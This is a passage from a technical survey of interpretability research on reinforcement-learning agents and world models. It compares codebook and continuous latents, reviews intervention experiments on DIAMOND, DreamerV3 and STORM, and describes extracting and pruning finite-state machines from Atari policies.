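In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed an agent of the same type, but one that receives images, and found that they could read its plans without probes. The 32 numbers at each square belong to 32 channels, and each channel forms a map of the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers. Twenty are active where a box will move in a particular direction, and ten do the same for the agent. Another 29 combine several directions, 16 represent the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 had no meaning the researchers could identify.

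The researchers checked the labels by changing the channels to make the agent choose a different move. Over 10,000 recorded moves, this worked 86.3 per cent of the time with the box channels and 53.2 per cent with the agent channels. Using probe directions for the same two concepts instead worked 82.5 and 20.7 per cent of the time. The agent channels score lower partly because they affect the move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included cases where it was.

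Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that carry paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, whereas erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3 per cent.

These channels are real-valued, but they behave much as one would hope discrete codes would. Most have a label, and changing a labelled channel usually has the effect its label implies. They are less unique than one would hope, since each direction has three to six box channels. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channel in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points.

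The result also shows that Friede and colleagues' argument about rotated axes does not apply to every continuous latent. In the Sokoban agent, each channel passes separately through gates and squashing functions, so a rotation would change the computation. The agent's encoder has no such functions between its layers, so, as Taufeeque and colleagues note, its individual axes have no special status.

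### Do most neurons have one job?

The case for codebooks rests partly on the belief that individual numbers in a continuous network mix too many unrelated things to be interpreted. Anthropic (2023) expressed this belief in a study of language models. It described the neuron, a component of a network layer that outputs one number, as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

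*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers had misread such evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In Cammarata's view, many apparent mixtures are a single concept that branched out during training. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair.

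Cammarata treats the 90 per cent as a rough guide because it depends on how closely related two jobs must be to count as one and on how many weak activations to include. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more formally in a related model. Most neurons had either one role or one role that dominated their effect on the output, though some had a mixture of roles. Written descriptions predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text. Tigges and colleagues also switched neurons off and substituted activity simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

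In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

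Heat maps and crops show what activates a code or neuron, but they can miss its role. The inputs that activate the "John" neuron look like a jumble, and its role becomes clear only from its effect. Some IRIS codes with jumbled crops could conceivably have a consistent effect too, although swapping token 191 in Breakout gave varied results, which is not encouraging.

Clear neurons would not make a whole computation easy to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 language models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, though these made up a smaller share of the larger model's neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90 per cent estimate itself. Shone and Dunlap likewise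 found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

These findings weaken the premise that continuous networks are unreadable without a codebook, but they come from language and image models, not agents. Network size may also matter, since the small network in which Tamkin and colleagues' codes clearly beat single neurons had too few neurons for the states it had to track. Some agents have both tokens and neurons. The IRIS transformer, for example, has neurons between its discrete inputs and outputs. A fair comparison would apply one labelling method to the codes of IRIS, the neurons of its transformer and the neurons of DIAMOND, and would score each label by how the forecast changes when the experimenter changes the labelled unit.

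## Does changing a code change what the model predicts?

To score a label by its effect on the forecast, an experimenter has to change the labelled unit and compare the forecasts before and after. Codebooks and continuous latents respond quite differently to such changes, so an experiment designed for one can give misleading results when used on the other.

### Pushing a number and swapping a code

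In the three-code example, the encoder's output was (0.7, 0.2) and the nearest code was (1, 0). Suppose an experimenter moves that output left or right before the nearest-code step.

| Push | Output after the push | Token | What the decoder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.7, 0.2) | 2 | (1, 0) |
| Left by 0.1 | (0.6, 0.2) | 2 | (1, 0) |
| Left by 0.3 | (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Left by 3 | (−2.3, 0.2) | 1 | (0, 0) |
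| Right by 3 | (3.7, 0.2) | 2 | (1, 0) |

With a continuous latent, the decoder would receive the pushed numbers directly, so even a push of 0.1 would change its input. With a codebook, a push either does nothing or replaces the whole code. The boundary between the first two codes is at 0.5, halfway between them. Pushing right never changes the code, because no other code lies in that direction, and no horizontal push produces token 3.

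*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) uses vector quantization to defend agents against small malicious changes to their input, which have no effect if they leave the code unchanged. An experimenter's edits can also have no effect for this reason.

An experimenter can alter a categorical latent by changing its logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. If three classes have probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, adding 1 to the third logit raises that class's probability from 20 to 40 per cent. But the program still draws only one class. If it uses the same random numbers as before, the drawn class changes about one time in five, and the rest of the time the change to the logit has no effect.

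Replacing one token with another is a more natural experiment on a discrete latent. Lu did this in Breakout and Zhang did it in the IRIS transformer, and both found that swaps can change the output. When Tamkin and colleagues swapped codes in their artificial state machine, the change also matched the codes' labels. An IRIS frame allows 16 × 511 = 8,176 single swaps, so an experimenter could try them all. Friede and colleagues similarly note that a person can step through their ordered categories because the possible values are known beforehand. *Disentanglement of Latent Representations via Causal Interventions* (2023) trains a network to work out which codes should replace the current ones after a given intervention.

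The drawback is that a swap has no adjustable strength. If replacing a token moves both the ball and the paddle, the experimenter can't try a tenth of the swap to see which moves first. It is also unclear how large a change to a continuous latent must be to match one swap.

### A low score for codebooks

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, where they compared five types of autoencoder with continuous latents and one with a codebook of 512 codes. They trained each type three times on each of five image datasets, for a total of 90 runs, none of which involved an agent.

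They then set one latent number at a time to values between −3 and 3, left the others alone, and measured how much the decoded picture changed. They call the result causal effect strength:

$$\mathrm{CES}(i)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\|D(z)-D(\tilde z_i)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here z is the latent for image x, z̃ᵢ is the same latent with its i-th number replaced, and D is the decoder. The table shows the average over all the numbers in the latent.

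| Dataset | Standard continuous type | Lowest of the five continuous types | Vector-quantised type |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.23 | 5.02 | 0.17 |
| 3DShapes | 22.85 | 18.84 | 9.42 |
| MPI3D | 4.72 | 2.62 | 1.68 |
| CelebA | 15.86 | 14.53 | 2.27 |
| SmallNORB | 3.40 | 2.37 | 1.82 |

The vector-quantised type has the lowest score on every dataset. Its score is nearly zero only on dSprites, a dataset of simple black-and-white shapes, although Roy and colleagues describe it as nearly zero on all of them. On SmallNORB, it scores about three-quarters as high as the lowest-scoring continuous type.

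When Roy and colleagues changed the vector-quantised model's ten latent numbers on dSprites, nine seemed to have almost no effect on the picture. The model's codes must have some effect, because it reconstructed these images more accurately than any of the other models. Roy and colleagues explain that they changed the numbers before the nearest-code step, which mapped most of them back to the same code. They therefore treat this result as a limit of the measure rather than a finding about codes, and leave direct swaps of code indices to future work.

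How much the sweep from −3 to 3 covers also depends on the design. In the continuous autoencoders, a penalty keeps the latent close to a standard normal distribution, so the sweep covers nearly its whole range. No such penalty fixes the scale of a codebook, so the same sweep might cross many boundaries between codes on one dataset and hardly any on another. This could be why the scores vary so much.

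Another of the paper's measures fails in the opposite direction. Intervention specificity is high when a change to the latent affects only a small part of the picture, but the formula divides by a quantity that approaches zero as fewer pixels change, so scores can become extremely large. On dSprites, the continuous types scored about 0.19 and the vector-quantised type more than 200,000, a roughly millionfold gap that is too large to reflect a real difference in precision.

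Snapping doesn't explain all of the codebook's poor results. The codebook also had the lowest Mutual Information Gap on all five datasets, and that measure requires no intervention. But it may also be a poor fit for codebooks, because it measures meaning in the separate numbers of a latent vector, while the unit in a codebook is the whole code.

### Editing a forecast and letting it run

The effect of an edit to a world model can change over time, because the model feeds its predictions back into itself. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore counts an edit as successful only if, after one change to a recurrent state of 192 numbers, the model continues the intended alternative future by itself for 12 steps and preserves what the edit was not supposed to change.

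In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked edits over time in three world models: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. Like DreamerV3, STORM has a categorical latent, but it uses a transformer's record of earlier steps as its memory. The tasks were Crafter, Cartpole and CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels.

Yao and colleagues had also planned to use Breakout, but a detector found the ball in 86 per cent of the frames that DIAMOND predicted, 5 per cent of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's. They do not present this as a general weakness of STORM's or DreamerV3's design, and STORM's training had been interrupted. But nobody could have tested whether a code in this DreamerV3 model represented the ball by changing the code and checking whether the ball moved in the predicted frames.

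In each trial, the model receives some real frames and then predicts four frames by itself. While it predicts the next one, the experimenters edit its internal state once. It then predicts eight more frames without interference. A twin run uses the same starting frames, actions and random numbers but has no edit. The experimenters score every predicted frame against the real one from 0 to 100, using the overlap of the cart and pole in Cartpole, the accuracy of the tiles in Crafter and the accuracy of the terrain in CoinRun. If q(h) is the score h frames after the edited frame, the two main measures are

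$$\text{immediate gain}=q_{\text{edited}}(0)-q_{\text{twin}}(0)$$

$$\text{sustained gain}=\frac18\sum_{h=1}^{8}\bigl[q_{\text{edited}}(h)-q_{\text{twin}}(h)\bigr]$$

For example, one edit to STORM in CoinRun immediately raised terrain accuracy by 24.2 points, from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent. Eight frames later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0 per cent, but it was still 8.7 points above the unedited twin's 61.3 per cent. The sustained gain was 14.7 points.

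In DIAMOND, the edit changes real-valued activations near the end of the denoising network. In DreamerV3 and STORM, it changes the logits of the categorical latent just before the model samples the classes. So these experimenters, like Roy and colleagues, did not swap codes directly. An edit to DreamerV3 or STORM has an effect only if it changes at least one sampled class.

As a benchmark, Yao and colleagues used a reference patch, which overwrites the edited part of the state with the values the model would have computed from the real frame. This gives the model the answer, so it shows how much an edit at that point can achieve. They compared it with ten editors that learned corrections from training examples. Some added an average correction, two used probe directions much as Zhang did, and others trained a small model to choose a correction for each case. The table shows gains in points,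 and its last column shows whichever of the ten editors did best on the test data.

| World model and task | Reference patch, immediate | Reference patch, sustained | Best learned editor, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
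| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference patch improved later predictions in all nine combinations, so changing the categorical latent changes what DreamerV3 and STORM predict. The content of the change matters as well as its size. When Yao and colleagues gave DreamerV3 a reference from eight frames earlier in Crafter, the edit was about as large as before, but the immediate gain fell from 2.7 points to −0.5.

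On the CoinRun levels used for development, DreamerV3's unedited forecasts already got 94 per cent of the terrain right, compared with 82 per cent for DIAMOND, so DreamerV3 had fewer errors to correct. The edits also enter the two models at different points. DreamerV3's smaller gains therefore do not show that codes are harder to edit.

### Corrections that did not carry over

The learned editors were unreliable. Across ten editors and nine combinations, the sustained gain was lower on the test data than on the validation data in 68 of 90 cases. In 25 cases, an editor that had helped on the validation data made the test forecasts worse.

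Scores were likely to fall somewhat on the test data, because Yao and colleagues had chosen each editor's strength by its validation score. But some reversals were large. For example, an editor that pushed DIAMOND along probe directions in Crafter gained 4.6 points on the validation data and lost 1.1 points on the test data.

Applying the reference patch's direction at a learned editor's strength showed whether the editor's pushes were too weak or in the wrong direction. For one editor of DIAMOND in Crafter, the rescaled patch gained only 0.48 points, compared with 10.76 at full strength, so the editor's pushes were mainly too weak. For an editor of DreamerV3 in the same game, the rescaled patch still helped while the editor did harm, so the editor was pushing in the wrong direction.

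An editor is based on an interpretation of the latent, namely that a certain change to its numbers will produce a certain change in the scene. When an editor fails in new episodes, that interpretation held only for the editor's training examples. However, these editors had only 15 to 36 training examples each, and Yao and colleagues caution that the results do not show what editors trained on more data could achieve.

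A learned editor beat the reference patch only for DreamerV3 in Cartpole, where the editor gained 3.22 points and the patch gained 0.92. A random edit of the same size gained 0.24. The editor therefore produced a more useful latent than the one the model would have computed from the real frame. One possible reason is that the reference patch leaves the recurrent state unchanged, so it combines an accurate latent with a memory that has already drifted from reality.

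Yao and colleagues trained the winning editor on the edited frame alone, and also trained a version on the four frames after the edit. For DIAMOND in Cartpole, the four-frame version raised the sustained gain from 0.32 to 3.24, but in CoinRun it turned a gain of 0.39 into a loss of 1.17.

### Where the effect of an edit is stored

An edit changes one step of a run, yet its effect can last for dozens of steps, so some part of the model must carry it forward. In DreamerV3, the carrier could be the categorical latent, the recurrent state or both. Yao and colleagues tested this by resetting one part at a time:

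1. At step 0, they edit the logits. The model draws an altered latent and predicts a frame.
2. At step 1, the model computes its next recurrent state and draws its next latent. Both may now differ from those in the twin run.
3. The experimenters replace one of the two with the twin's version and keep the other.
4. The model continues to step 24 with the same actions and random numbers as the twin, and the experimenters average the remaining gain over steps 9 to 24.

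As a check, they also reset both parts, which reproduced the twin's future exactly.

STORM's memory is the transformer's record of past steps. DIAMOND's frame predictor has neither a latent nor a memory, so Yao and colleagues treated the newest generated frame as its latent and the three frames before it as its memory. The table shows how many points of the reference patch's gain remained.

| World model and task | Nothing reset | Latent (or newest frame) reset | Memory reset |
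|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 0.61 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| STORM, Crafter | 1.88 | 0.87 | 1.39 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 1.78 | −1.24 | 1.56 |
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |

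In DreamerV3, the effect of an edit persists after the latent is reset to its normal value but almost disappears after the recurrent state is reset. The pattern is less clear in Crafter, where more than a quarter of a small gain remains after the recurrent state is reset. It is clearest for the learned editor that did well in Cartpole. Its later gain of 4.75 points was still 4.74 after the latent was reset, but only 0.20 after the recurrent state was reset.

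A reset creates a combination of latent and memory that the model would not have produced, and this mismatch could itself do damage. Yao and colleagues tested this by repeating the resets after random edits of the same size. In Cartpole, resetting the memory caused a loss of 1.10 points after the reference patch but only 0.15 after a random edit, so mismatch explains little of the loss. They ran this check on DreamerV3 only in Cartpole.

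Part of the result follows from DreamerV3's architecture. When the model predicts without seeing real frames, it draws each latent from the recurrent state alone, so an edit to one latent can affect later predictions only through the next recurrent state. In the experiment, the next latent also carried hardly any of the effect by itself, possibly for the same reason as in the three-code example. If the edit shifts the recurrent state only slightly, most of the 32 variables may still draw the same classes as in the twin run, while the real numbers in the recurrent state preserve the shift.

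In DIAMOND, which has no codebook, nearly all of an edit's effect passes through the newest frame, so the model stores the effect in a picture anyone can look at. DreamerV3 has discrete latents but stores the effect in a long vector of real numbers.

### What someone reading only the codes would miss

After the latent reset, the edited run and its twin have identical codes at step 1. They also have the same actions and random numbers from then on, yet they predict different futures. Someone who looked only at the codes at that step couldn't tell the two runs apart. The codes might differ again later, because the model draws them from the recurrent state, but by then the cause would be several steps in the past.

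In principle, the complete history of codes contains the missing information, because the recurrent state is computed from earlier latents and actions. But to extract it, a reader would have to repeat the network's arithmetic for the whole episode, and a dictionary of codes would not help. IRIS is easier to interpret in this respect because its transformer uses tokens and actions from at most the last 20 time steps.

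Codes can also omit information the model had just before drawing them. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether a probe could read a task-related quantity from six parts of DreamerV3 at four stages of training. Only the logits that the encoder computes from the real frame passed the tests at every stage. The drawn classes, the most probable classes, the recurrent state, and the drawn classes combined with the recurrent state all failed at every stage. Even with 1,024 draws from the same probabilities, the classes did not match the logits.

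DreamerV3's policy receives the drawn classes and the recurrent state but not the logits. In this case, a successful probe on the logits would have suggested that the agent had access to a fact, even though the same kind of probe could not find that fact in the policy's input. A different kind of probe might still have found it there because, as Vakalis notes, these tests depend on the type of probe.

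The recurrent state failed these tests, although it carried the effects of edits in Yao and colleagues' experiments. The scrambled CartPole state showed that these findings are compatible, because it supported perfect predictions even though a linear probe performed poorly on it.

### Continuous models mispredict interventions too

Vakalis's main experiments, which changed the action instead of editing the latent, show that continuous world models can also make badly wrong predictions. Starting from the same real situation, Vakalis ran the same actions in the simulator and in the world model, and compared how much each action changed the outcome after five steps.

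Before judging a forecast, Vakalis checked that a probe could read the relevant quantity from the model's current state, and that it could detect the action's real effect when the model encoded the actual outcome. Otherwise, a poor probe could make a good forecast look wrong. The table gives R² scores for two continuous models, LeWM and PreJEPA. The quantity was torso speed in Cheetah, a simulated runner, and hinge speed in Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge.

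| Model and task | Training runs | Effect of the action, read from actual outcomes | Effect of the action, read from the model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, Cheetah | 3 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, Cheetah | 5 | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWM, Finger Spin | 3 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 |

In Cheetah, LeWM's forecasts were much worse than predicting that the action would make no difference. Its latent changed in roughly the right direction, but the change in speed that a probe read from it was almost unrelated to the true effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The same probe read the runner's current speed reasonably well (R² of about 0.6), so a person using it would know roughly how fast the runner was moving and still be misled about what an action would do.

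PreJEPA underestimated the effects instead, and LeWM's results in Finger Spin varied widely between training runs. In all 11 runs, though, the forecasts were less accurate than readings from the actual outcomes.

Resani and Shi (2026) suggest in *Do-JEPA* that one reason is that world models learn to predict what happens next, and this objective doesn't separate what an action caused from what merely happened at the same time. They restarted a simulator from the same saved state with two different actions and trained the model to predict the difference between the outcomes. This reduced LeWM's error in predicting the effects of actions by 28.4 per cent compared with a control trained on the same data.

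Vakalis did not test DreamerV3's forecasts in this way, so the study can't show which kind of latent better predicts the effects of interventions. *Biased Dreams* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison because it examines Dreamer world models with Gaussian and with categorical latents. Certain regions of the latent space attracted imagined runs in both versions and in every task tested, so making the latent discrete did not remove this fault.

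Edits to continuous latents can also have several effects at once, as token 191 did in Breakout. In *Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022), changing one number in a standard recurrent latent altered several properties of the simulated scene, while the same kind of change altered only one property in a model designed to separate causes from one another.

### From the forecast to the chosen action

None of these experiments tests whether an edited code affects what an agent does. Yao and colleagues used the same future actions in the edited and unedited runs, so the policy could not respond to the edit. Vakalis compared real and predicted effects but did not test whether a planner would choose worse actions. Roy and colleagues studied autoencoders that had no policy.

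The DreamerV3 policy could respond to an edit to either of its inputs, the discrete latent or the continuous recurrent state. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) gives some evidence that the continuous state matters. It compares versions of a similar agent whose policies all receive the latent for the current observation, but each with a different internal memory state. In some memory tests, one version performed worse than the others. The policies were trained separately, though, so the result does not show how a single policy would react to an edit.

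In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding* (2022), a policy for balancing a pole on a cart passes its internal state through a codebook of eight codes, only some of which it uses. On a plot of the internal states, those that lead to one action are mostly on the left and those that lead to the other are mostly on the right. The plot shows that codes and actions are correlated, which is weaker evidence than swapping a code and observing a different action. Pravetz swapped codes in the Go agent, and the chosen move often changed, but the codes had no labels, so nobody could say in advance what the new move should be.

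*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows the importance of specifying the expected action first. A probe on the model's continuous internal state predicted how decided the model was between actions, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But pushing the state towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, as often as a random push of the same size. When the whole state was replaced with one from a situation where the model preferred another action, the action changed in 25.0 per cent of cases and changed to the intended one in 20.8 per cent.

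The Sokoban agents, which have no codebook, provide clear evidence that an edit with a known meaning can affect an agent's action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) also uses continuous latents, but works backwards from the action. It moves an agent's latent in a direction that makes a different action more likely, then generates the corresponding game state. A person can compare this state with the original to see what would have changed the agent's action.

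Experimenters could run a similar search with codes. In IRIS, they could make each of the 8,176 single swaps, redraw the frame, and record which swaps change the policy's action and whether the change fits the codes' labels. In DreamerV3, they could change one class in the latent, keep the recurrent state fixed and read off the new action probabilities. To measure only that code's effect on later moves, they would also have to reset the recurrent state at the next step.

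## Can a policy be turned into a finite-state machine and read?

DreamerV3's recurrent state can retain the effect of an edited code after the code itself has changed back, so a list of codes cannot fully explain the agent's actions. A policy with discrete memory would not have this problem. If it has a finite number of memory states and possible inputs, the whole policy can be written as a table, and a person can trace any decision from row to row.

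Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted finite-state machines from agents that had learned with an ordinary continuous memory, and described each machine in a table. A finite-state machine is a finite list of states with rules for moving between them. In these machines, each state also has an assigned action.

### From a recurrent network to a table

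Koul and colleagues add the codes after training because they could not train networks with discrete memory from scratch to play Atari well. Their method has seven steps.

1. *Train the policy as usual.* The Atari agents turn each frame into a vector of features f and keep a recurrent state h of 32 real numbers, from which they choose the action.
2. *Collect examples.* The agent plays, and the researchers save f and h at every step. In Atari they add random moves to make the examples more varied.
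3. *Train two autoencoders*, one to reproduce f and one to reproduce h. Each squeezes its input through a narrow layer whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1. The string of these values is the code.
4. *Insert both autoencoders into the network*, so that features and memory pass through them at every time step. The policy now has to work with whatever the codes preserve.
5. *Fine-tune.* If the agent plays worse, the researchers train the altered network to match the original's action probabilities.
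6. *Record transitions.* The agent plays again. Every distinct memory code becomes a state, every distinct feature code becomes an observation symbol, and the table lists which state followed each combination.
7. *Minimise the machine* by merging states and symbols that the table gives no reason to keep apart.

The rounding in step 3 needs the straight-through gradient, like the codebooks in IRIS. It also needs an unusual activation function, because the common choice, tanh, is steep around zero and its outputs rarely settle there. Koul and colleagues use

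$$\phi(x)=1.5\tanh(x)+0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

which has a slope of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 at zero. A layer of 64 such units allows about 3 × 10^30 codes, but no Atari agent used more than 2,621 memory codes.

### Minimising a machine by hand

Suppose step 6 produced this table for an agent in a toy version of Pong, with one symbol for a high ball and one for a low ball.

| State | Action | Next state if the ball is high | Next state if the ball is low |
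|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Up | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Up | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Down | 2 | 4 |

Two states can be merged if they lead to the same actions for every sequence of observations. Only states 2 and 3 have the same action, "up", so only they could be merged. A high ball moves the machine from either state to the other, and a low ball moves it from either state to state 4. The two states therefore always lead to the same actions, so they become one state.

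From every state in the merged machine, a high ball leads to "up" and a low ball leads to "down". The policy therefore consists of two rules about the current frame and uses no memory.

If we change one entry so that a low ball in state 3 leads to state 2, a low ball produces "down" after state 2 but "up" after state 3. The two states can't merge, and this policy does use memory, because its action depends on what happened before the current frame.

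Koul and colleagues first tried the method on artificial tasks with known minimal machines. One task required only the current observation, one required only memory, and one required both. In 11 of 12 attempts, the method recovered the correct machine exactly, in one case after shrinking 91 states to 10. Another task was to accept strings of binary digits that never contain three zeros in a row. The method reduced 17 states to the known minimum of 4. Three of these track whether the string so far ends in no zeros, one or two, and the fourth records that three in a row have already appeared.

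### What the Atari machines revealed about memory

The table shows the highest-scoring machine for each of six Atari games. Where several machines tied, it shows the smallest.

| Game | Original network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
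| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

In Pong, as in the toy example, the observation symbol alone determines the next state, so Koul and colleagues conclude that the policy needs no memory. In Freeway and Bowling, every frame gets the same symbol, so the image cannot influence the moves. The Freeway machine always presses "up". The Bowling machine plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice by watching the game. A policy like this, whose actions depend only on the time step, is called open-loop. The other three machines use both memory and observations.

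The Breakout and Space Invaders machines are poor copies of their networks. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. This moment is rare and the autoencoders reproduced it badly, so the machine waits until time runs out. Someone reading that machine would be studying a different player from the original network.

Koul and colleagues did not try to work out what the states and symbols of the Atari machines meant.

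### Three states that nobody could explain

Two of the three researchers returned to that problem in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021). They found the minimised machines very hard to interpret, because a single state covered moments with nothing in common that a person could see. For example, one state in the Ms Pac-Man machine covers an early frame full of rewards, one with no ghost nearby, one with a ghost very close, and one from near the end of the game.

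Danesh and colleagues explain that minimisation preserves what a machine does and takes no account of what its states mean. Gaps in the table probably made this worse. The table contains only transitions that occurred during play, and the minimisation algorithm, which Paull and Unger published in 1959, was designed for tables with missing entries. Suppose a game repeats the same four frames, and each frame gets its own symbol:

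| State | Action | After a | After b | After c | After d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | 2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | Up | – | 3 | – | – |
| 3 | Down | – | – | 4 | – |
| 4 | Up | – | – | – | 1 |

States 2 and 4 both output "up", and no recorded entry distinguishes them, so they can merge even if their frames look completely different. In the merged machine, a and c lead to "up", b to "down" and d to "stay". The recording fits both a policy that reacts to the current frame without memory and one that repeats "stay, up, down, up" regardless of what is on the screen.

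The recorded Pong machine, with 373 states and 372 observation symbols, resembles this example. The finding that Pong needs no memory may therefore reflect the recording more than the network. Danesh and colleagues later reduced their own Pong machines to ones that ignore observations, and these also scored 21.

Scores in tasks with random starting positions also suggest that gaps in the recorded table matter. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, one recorded machine scored 204.9 and its minimised version scored 147. Minimising a complete table would not change the machine's behaviour, so apart from luck in the test episodes, the drop must come from situations the recording did not cover.

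### Deleting branches instead of merging states

Danesh and colleagues kept the large machine and simplified only its diagram, so the machine's behavior did not change. They replaced each run of states without branches with a single arrow, unrolled loops that the agent always left at the same point, and merged parallel arrows between the same two states. They also collapsed the periods at the start and end of a game when the agent's actions have no effect. The remaining states are the decision points, where the next step depends on the observation.

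They then tested whether each decision point mattered, using a procedure they call functional pruning:

1. Pick a decision point and delete its least-used branch.
2. Whenever the machine would have taken that branch, send it down the most-used branch instead.
3. Play the game. If the score falls by more than a set tolerance, restore the branch. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat with the next branch.

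They built two machines for each task, one with shorter codes and one with longer codes. The table gives both results where they differ.

| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 530 and 546 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,274 and 1,097 |
| Breakout | 4 and 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 | 2,365 and 1,598 |
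| Ms Pac-Man | 43 and 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 and 3,080 | 612 and 776 |
| Pong | 0 and 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 383 and 271 |
| Seaquest | 46 and 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 | 1,679 and 1,834 |
| Space Invaders | 102 and 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 | 1,314 and 1,832 |
| CartPole | 6 and 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 | 4 |
| Acrobot | 9 and 79 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 and −79.9 | 4 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 and 249 | 184 and 230 | 180.4 and 204.9 | 172.2 and 197.3 | 1,387 and 1,321 |

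In all seven Atari games, Danesh and colleagues could remove every branch that depended on the observation without lowering the score. They repeated the experiment with agents trained by another algorithm, R2D2, some of which scored far higher (about 381,000 in Seaquest, for example). The finite-state machines made from these agents also ended up with no branches that depended on the observation.

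The pruned CartPole machine is easy to read. It has one state that pushes the cart left and one that pushes it right, and it switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. In Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing up to a given height, the machine alternates between turning one way and the other as the arm's joints change direction, which builds momentum.

### Why the discrete form helped

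Danesh and colleagues also made heat maps of the decision points, and the pruning showed how misleading these could be. For each decision point, they took two frames, o₁ and o₂, that led to different branches. They then calculated how much each pixel i contributed to the difference in a feature f that the encoder computes just before rounding:

$$\sum_i S_i(o_1,o_2)=f(o_1)-f(o_2)$$

In Pong, the simplified drawing had one decision point, which the machine reached once per round and which led to three loops. The ball starts from a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the machine had learned a separate loop for each case. The heat map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the agent was choosing its shot based on the ball's position, even though the two frames were almost identical. After pruning, one loop was enough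 to win every round.

In Ms Pac-Man, the researchers could delete every branch from the machines, and one machine even gained 20 points. A heat map had suggested that the agent was watching for danger, because it highlighted a place where Pac-Man might be and, more faintly, a place where a ghost might be. The deletion showed that the highlighted difference did not help the agent to score. Atrey and colleagues had already warned that a heat map cannot establish why an agent acts.

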